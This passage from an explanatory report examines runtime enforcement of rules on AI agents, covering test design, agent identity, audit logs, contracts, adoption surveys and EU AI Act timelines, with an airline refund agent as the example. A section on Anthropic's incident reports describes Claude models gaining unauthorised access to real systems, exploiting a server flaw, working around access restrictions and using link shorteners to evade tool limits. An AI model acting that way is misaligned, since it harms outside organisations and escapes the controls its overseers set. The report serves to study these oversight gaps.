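- **Inconsistency**, when studies disagree.
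- **Indirectness**, when the test differs from real use.
- **Imprecision**, such as relying on a single study or too few tasks.

The seven claims with the lowest grade, "very low", each lost a level for study limitations, indirectness and imprecision. This grade means the true figure is likely to differ substantially from the reported one, not that the claim is false. The seven include the perfect compliance scores of runtime monitors in narrow fields, ProbGuard's early warnings and the verifier tax. The other two claims were rated "moderate": that none of 16 agents scored above 60% on a large safety benchmark, and that models translate English into temporal logic with correct syntax more than 90% of the time.

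The grades are reasonable as a general warning, but the review has serious weaknesses. One person did the original screening and did not keep the individual records. When three of the review's authors later repeated the search, it returned only 13 of the 38 studies. They found 11 relevant papers that the review had missed, 10 of which were available when the original search was done. They also judged three of the included papers to be outside the review's scope.

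The review's starting level is also generous, because GRADE normally starts observational studies at "low". The review says that readers who prefer this stricter standard should lower every grade by one level.

The review also overstates the original results on the verifier tax. It lists the claim as "Enforcement reduces SSR", but the safe success rate (SSR) was no lower with Triad-Safety than without a verifier for either model in either field. The review also says that agents found other unsafe routes after a block, but they invented identifiers without a verifier too. The results support a narrower claim, that a language-model verifier did little to help two weak models complete tasks safely.

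### Designing a fair test

The airline can test its own rules more directly than any of these studies. A fair test could work like this:

1. **Choose the cases.** Draw routine refunds at random from past records. Add separate groups of requests that the agent should refuse, attempted frauds, and harmless cases close to a limit, such as a refund of exactly 500 dollars.
2. **Run every case in each setup.** Compare no enforcement, denials without a reason and denials with a reason. Keep the model, the tools and the policy text in the prompt the same.
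3. **Repeat the runs.** The agent and the simulated customer both vary, so one run per case can't show whether a different result came from the rules.
4. **Score the results without knowing the setup.** Record whether the customer got the right outcome, whether the agent broke a rule, and whether the system blocked a legitimate action.
5. **Count the costs.** Include model calls, waiting time and the time staff spend on escalated cases.

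The agent has to run live in every setup. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) shows that once blocking changes what an agent proposes next, recordings made without the guard may not predict the balance between missed violations and false blocks. Replaying these recordings is still an easy way to find faulty rules before the live test.

Adding new tasks reduces uncertainty more than repeating the same ones many times. For GPT-4o-mini, Reddy and colleagues' 95% interval for the improvement ran from 4.0 to 21.2 points with five runs per task, and from 4.1 to 21.3 with fifteen. Tripling the runs hardly narrowed the interval because most of the uncertainty came from having only 50 tasks. Their interval for GPT-5.2 was about 10 points on either side of the estimate. Narrowing it to 2 points on either side would take roughly 26 times as many tasks, or about 1,300, if results varied as much from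 task to task.

The scorer must be separate from the policy engine. Otherwise, the enforced agent would have no violations by definition, even if R2 had the wrong limit. Yu and colleagues knew of no comparable enforcement system whose developers had reported violation rates from an independent checker. The airline could ask someone who hasn't seen the formal rules to write the scoring program from the original policy, and use payment records to confirm what the agent paid. People should also review a sample of conversations, because the scoring program can contain mistakes too.

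Finally, the airline should compare the added cost of enforcement with the number of additional tasks completed safely. Suppose enforcement raises the cost of 100 conversations from 10 dollars to 20 and the number of tasks completed safely from 90 to 94. Each additional task then costs 2.50 dollars, which the airline can compare with the cost of having staff handle it. The airline should report serious violations separately, since preventing one payment to an impostor may be worth far more than completing one more routine refund.

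## Finding out whether the needed infrastructure is in place

The airline can write R1 and R2 by itself, but enforcing them requires products, records and legal powers that depend on other organisations. If the airline rents its agent, the supplier has to give the airline a way to block a payment. If a customer uses their own agent to claim a refund, the airline needs a way to tell whose agent it is. The table lists six such needs and separates what an organisation could obtain in late 2026 from the evidence about actual use.

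| Need | Available? | In use? |
|---|---|---|
| A hook before each action, where a program can block it | Yes, from large vendors and as open-source software | Unclear |
| A verifiable identity for each agent | Mostly within one company, rarely between companies | 1 of 30 leading agents signs its web requests |
| Logs that can explain a decision | Partly: many formats exist, but a valid log can lack the key facts | Unclear |
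| Shared formats | For connecting tools, much less for rules and logs | 20 of 30 agents support the main tool protocol |
| Test results for the agent itself | Yes, the methods exist | 4 of 30 agents have their own published safety evaluation |
| Somebody entitled to demand the rest | In the EU, for high-risk systems, from December 2027 | Not yet |

### Thirty agents and what their developers disclose

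For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked up 45 facts about each of 30 widely used agents, such as ChatGPT Agent, Claude Code and Microsoft Copilot Studio. They started from 95 candidates and kept general-purpose products that anyone can obtain and that can make at least three tool calls without help. Seven of the researchers filled in the entries from public sources, and a second person reviewed each one. The developers then had four weeks to correct their entries; 23% replied, and only four of the 30 offered substantive comments.

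The index rates autonomy on a five-level scale that describes the user's role. At level 1 the user directs every step, at level 4 the user approves what the agent proposes, and at level 5 the user only watches. The refund agent would be at level 4 for refunds above 500 dollars and at level 5 for smaller ones.

Chat assistants that wait for the user after each turn work at levels 1 to 3. Browser agents, which click through websites on the user's behalf, work at levels 4 and 5. On platforms where businesses build their own agents, a person sets up the agent at level 1 or 2, but the finished agent often runs at levels 3 to 5. An event such as an incoming email can start it with nobody involved. In that case no person sees the action before it takes effect, so a runtime rule may be the only check.

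Developers publish much less about safety than about features. The index has eight safety entries per agent, and the researchers found no public information for 135 of the 240 entries (56%). The share was 66% for the business platforms, one of which the airline might well use.

ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use have their own system cards, which cover the tests and risks of the agent and not just of the model inside it. (One passage of the paper counts only two such agents, but its main findings name all four.) The distinction matters because planning, memory and tools can make an agent behave differently from its model in a chat window. According to AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, the project's summary page, 13 of the agents operate at frontier levels of autonomy, and only these four disclose any safety evaluation of the agent itself. Developers disclose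 no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents, and the researchers found documented outside testing for only three.

These figures measure what developers disclose, so they are better evidence of how little a customer can learn before choosing a product than of what developers do in practice. Staufer and colleagues did not test the agents, so a company that tests thoroughly and publishes nothing looks the same in the index as one that never tests. The index can also make an agent look safer than it is, because a documented stop button may not work. It describes the situation on 31 December 2025, and some developers have probably published more since then. It also leaves out specialised and in-house agents, so the airline's refund agent would not appear in it.

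### Places to block an action

Hooks are the most mature part of the infrastructure. Microsoft's and Amazon's products both provide them, and the open-source engines for Cedar and Rego can make the decisions. It also helps that 20 of the 30 agents support the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared protocol for connecting agents to outside tools. If the refund agent reaches the payment tool through MCP, the airline can in principle put a gateway on that connection without rewriting the agent. Another protocol, Agent-to-Agent (A2A), lets agents communicate with each other, but only six of the 30 support it, all of them business platforms.

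It is harder to tell how often agents come with checks switched on. Staufer and colleagues found that three developer tools ask for confirmation before sensitive operations such as editing files or running commands. Four browser agents ask before high-risk steps such as payments. Five of the 30 agents give the user no easy way to step in before a task finishes.

Default settings can also mislead a buyer. On HubSpot's Breeze, a platform for business agents, an agent's actions require approval by default, but an agent that starts automatically can run without approval. An airline that relied on such a setting for R2 might see it work in a demonstration, where an employee types the request, but then find that the agent acts without approval when incoming emails start it.

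Most of these confirmations also go to the user, who may be the wrong person to ask. When a customer wants 620 dollars, the airline's staff have to approve it. A confirmation box protects users from mistakes made on their behalf, but it does not enforce the organisation's rules on them.

Stopping an agent is a more basic form of control. Twenty agents have a documented way to pause or stop them, while four that run autonomously have none. On some business platforms, the only options are to stop every agent or withdraw the whole deployment. An airline with a faulty refund agent might have to switch off its booking agent too.

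### Knowing which agent is acting

A policy engine has to identify which agent is making a request and on whose behalf. Solutions to this problem already exist for use within one company. *Shaping the future of AI security*, a summary of NIST's plans by the law firm Hogan Lovells, lists several standards that NIST is considering for agents, including OAuth, which lets a program act for somebody with limited permissions, and SPIFFE, which gives running software an identity that other software can verify.

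Identification between companies is much weaker. A website can try to recognise an agent by its User-Agent string, a line of text in which a program identifies itself, but any program can send any string. For seven of the 30 agents, the developer publishes a stable string and the internet addresses the agent uses, so a website can check one against the other. Six agents instead send a string like the Chrome browser's from a home or local address, which makes them look like human visitors.

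Only ChatGPT Agent digitally signs its requests. The website checks each signature against a public key that OpenAI has published. A valid signature confirms that the request came from ChatGPT Agent, but not that the owner of the booking asked for the refund, so the airline would still need its own identity check for R1.

NIST, which runs an AI Agent Standards Initiative, was still asking companies basic questions in February 2026. Its concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) asked how they might identify agents, what information an agent's identity should contain and which standards already exist. In a submission to NIST the next month, the OpenID Foundation (2026) described the infrastructure for identity and access as "still maturing in its use and deployment". The foundation develops identity standards, so it has an interest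 in more work on them, but its members include companies that run identity and access systems every day.

Governments have the same problem with their own agents. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reported in August that, according to US intelligence official Doug Cossa, the government had no unified system for establishing AI agents' identity across its agencies.

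*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026), published on a NIST blog on 27 October, sets out design principles for such systems. It can guide designers, but vendors don't have to follow it.

According to Hogan Lovells, NIST's project also does not aim to identify external agents from untrusted sources, though later versions may. The project could therefore help the airline manage the identity of its own refund agent, but not that of an unknown agent claiming to represent a customer. Until that changes, the safest course is probably to treat such an agent like any anonymous visitor and verify the customer directly.

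### Records that look complete

In December 2025, users of Google's coding tool Antigravity reported that it had wiped a drive. The damage was obvious, but to explain such an event an investigator has to establish who authorised the action and which rules applied. Solozobov (2026), in *DEMM-Bench*, sorts what an investigator may need to know into eight properties. For a 620-dollar refund, they would translate into questions like these:

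| Property | Question about the refund |
|---|---|
| Actor | Which agent called the payment tool? |
| Authority | For which customer did it act, and who approved the refund? |
| Action | What did the agent request, and what did the tool pay? |
| Policy | Which version of R2 applied? |
| Basis of the decision | Which approval and identity check did the engine use? |
| Data and resources | Which booking and bank account did the refund affect? |
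| Context | Which model, prompt and tool versions were running? |
| Strength of the evidence | Is the entry signed, or is it only a line of text? |

DEMM-Bench tests whether keeping logs is enough for an organisation to answer these questions. It uses 64 artificial cases, drawn from eight kinds of record such as reasoning traces, signed chains of delegation and logs from tool firewalls. Some records are complete. In others, a program has removed the approvals, the policy or the version numbers, made two identities contradict each other, or kept only the final action. Because the program made the changes, Solozobov can calculate which questions can still be answered from each record.

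The benchmark then applies several simple methods for judging whether a record is sufficient. A method overclaims if it accepts a record that lacks something the question requires.

| Method | Cases in which it overclaims |
|---|---|
| Accept if a trace exists | 75% |
| Accept if the record fits its required format | 75% |
| Accept if a ledger entry exists, such as a signed or hash-chained one | 50% |
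| Check each property separately | 0% |

Checking each property is clearly the better approach, but the last row makes it look better than it is, because a program that rejected every record would also never overclaim. The method's average accuracy on the individual properties was only 56.25%, so an auditor could not rely on it alone.

Solozobov wrote the scenarios and decided how many records to damage, so the 75% also isn't an estimate of how many real logs are inadequate. The benchmark does demonstrate a kind of mistake. A log can exist, have the right format and carry a valid signature but still lack the approval that R2 requires. The same applies to AgentBound's signed receipts.

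Evidence about real systems is thin. Solozobov cites an audit of six open-source agent projects by Nian and colleagues (2026), who reported 617 security findings and argued that basic conditions for auditing are widely unmet. In the AI Agent Index, ten of the 30 agents provide detailed action traces and six provide summaries of their reasoning. Twelve offer no monitoring of use, or only a notice when the user reaches a limit. A business platform may keep fuller logs than it shows its users. For many platforms, Staufer and colleagues could not tell from public information whether a customer can monitor individual runs.

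Solozobov also looked at eight kinds of runtime product and found none with everything needed to reconstruct a decision and test it under different rules. This was a narrative survey, not a systematic search. The closest were two commercial products, from Styra and Permit.io, which can rerun past authorisation requests under changed rules. The airline could use one to count how many of last year's refunds would have gone to staff under a 300-dollar limit. But an agent's decision also depends on the model version, the prompt and the available tools, which these products were not designed to reconstruct.

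The number of formats is itself a problem. DEMM-Bench needs a separate adapter for each of its eight kinds of record before it can compare them. An airline that bought agents from several suppliers could have to do the same work each time an auditor asked a question.

### A breach that took seven months to find

Even adequate logs don't help until someone examines the right ones. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) documents an example. Anthropic was testing how well its Claude models could carry out cyberattacks. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected to the internet. In four incidents, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems belonging to other organisations.

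Finding all four took two searches:

1. **January 2026:** an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 caused one of the incidents.
2. **By 30 July:** Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed the three other incidents. The search relied on an AI agent and missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access.
3. **August:** staff noticed the missing set while they were collecting transcripts for METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. A scan of it revealed the January incident.
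4. **9 September:** Anthropic published its account of all four.

The January incident therefore went unnoticed for about seven months, although Anthropic had the transcript throughout. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents, with no others as severe or worse.

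A check before the action would have been much faster. If a gateway outside the test environment had denied all connections to the internet, it would have stopped the first attempt and could have raised an alarm the same day. This assumes the gateway didn't have the same configuration error, which is a good reason to have a different team maintain it.

A month later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described less serious behaviour on real websites, some of which US government agencies run. There were four kinds:

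- Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted a sensitive form when it should not have.
- It worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee.
- It used link-shortening services to get around limits in its tool for fetching web pages.

Anthropic says that the cases had minimal real-world impact and that it notified each agency. Link shorteners are a problem for runtime rules. A rule that compares a web address with a list of permitted sites, for example, also has to establish where a short link leads. Otherwise the agent can obey the rule as written and still reach a forbidden page.

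Both reports come from the company that made the model and ran most of the systems involved, so outsiders can't easily check whether the company found every problem. But few companies have as much reason or ability to search their agents' transcripts. An airline with a small technical team might take longer to notice a similar problem, or never notice it.

### Limits that exist only in a contract

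Companies also set limits on agents by contract. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) compared 14 terms of service and related documents for nine AI coding tools, as of February 2026. The providers generally let users own the tool's output and make users responsible for checking it.

The documents differ on who pays for a mistake. Anthropic's consumer terms cap its total liability at the amount the user paid or 100 dollars, whichever is greater. Replit's terms require users to compensate the company for losses from their use of the platform. OpenAI offers business customers some protection against legal claims over the model's output, but not if they "disabled, ignored, or did not use" the relevant safety features. To rely on that protection, a customer would need logs showing that the features were on.

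Treude's main finding for runtime rules is that these contracts restrict how people may use the tools but include no technical means of enforcing the restrictions, which leaves enforcement to users and their employers. If the airline's contract with a supplier forbids refunds to unverified customers, the clause will not stop such a refund, though the airline may have a claim afterward.

The study covered contracts and deliberately excluded technical documentation, so it doesn't show that the tools lack controls. The AI Agent Index lists several developer tools that prompt the user before running a command. The finding is about the gap between the two kinds of document, which means a customer can't tell from the contract which of its limits the software enforces. The sample is also small and consists mostly of standard terms that a large airline might be able to renegotiate.

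Treude proposes making such limits machine-readable. Tens of thousands of software projects already do something similar with files such as AGENTS.md, which give coding agents instructions and project rules. An agent that reads such a file is more likely to know the rules, but unless a separate program checks its actions, the file has the same weakness as a system prompt.

### What surveys of adoption measure

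How many organisations enforce rules while their agents are working? Surveys of agent adoption don't answer this, although their figures can easily give the impression that they do. Solozobov collects five estimates of how many organisations have agents in production:

| Survey | Estimate | Who is behind it |
|---|---|---|
| LangChain, 1,340 respondents | 57.3% | A maker of software for building agents |
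| Forrester | 24% | A market research firm |
| Deloitte | 11% | A consultancy |
| MIT Project NANDA | 5% | A university project |
| Capgemini | 2%, at scale | A consultancy |

The estimates vary widely partly because each survey sets its own threshold for "production". LangChain's respondents may also be unusually likely to build agents. McKinsey, another consultancy, surveyed 1,993 companies in June and July 2025, and 62% of respondents said their organisations were at least experimenting with agents. Staufer and colleagues, who report that result, warn that such figures are prone to conflicts of interest and hype. Consultancies and software makers both profit when companies worry about falling behind.

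A company with an agent in production may enforce dozens of runtime rules or none. To find out, researchers would have to ask whether a program outside the model can block a tool call, which tools the program covers, and how many calls it blocked in the past month. Asking about "guardrails" would be too vague, because a company could truthfully say it has them even if its only guardrail were one sentence in a prompt.

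### What EU law requires, and from when

If developers don't publish their test results voluntarily, somebody needs the power to demand them. The EU AI Act creates such powers for high-risk systems. It requires these systems to be able to record events automatically (Article 12) and sets duties on human oversight (Article 14) and accuracy (Article 15). The EU postponed these duties in July 2026, so none of them applies yet.

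| High-risk systems | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring (Annex III) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The European Parliament's *AI Act*, a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, gives the current dates. Papers from early 2026 may still give the original dates, which the European Union changed through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The regulation entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The regulation's introduction attributes a heavier burden on companies than expected to delays in the technical standards and in the national bodies that are supposed to supervise companies and assess their systems.

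The standards matter because, once the EU has published a harmonised standard in its Official Journal, a system that follows it is legally presumed to meet the Act's corresponding requirements. Without one, the provider has to work out what "appropriate" accuracy or oversight means and defend its answer. In May 2023, the European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for the standards on high-risk systems. They missed the April 2025 deadline and a second one that August.

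By October 2026, they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management in organisations that provide AI systems. The European Parliament lists the rest as under development. The Commission had not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models, such as the one inside the refund agent. It refers companies to a code of practice, which does not give them the same legal presumption.

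The refund agent would probably not be subject to the high-risk duties even after 2027. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives examples of high-risk uses in critical infrastructure, education, employment, credit scoring and biometric identification, but not refunds. The agent probably wouldn't count as part of an airline's transport safety either, because according to the amending regulation, a system meant only for purposes such as user assistance, service efficiency or convenience does not perform a safety function. An agent that decided who gets a job or a loan could be subject to the high-risk duties.

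Article 15 requires the provider of a high-risk system to state the system's accuracy, and how it was measured, in the instructions for use, but the Act does not set a minimum success rate. Aviation regulators do set a numerical limit for catastrophic failures.

A single figure for all agents would make little sense, because a wrong dose of medicine can do far more harm than a wrong refund. Harmonised standards could eventually specify how to measure accuracy for particular uses, which would at least make suppliers' figures comparable. Until then, the airline has to justify R3's 99% itself and decide whether to follow the Princeton team's advice on minimum scores before release.
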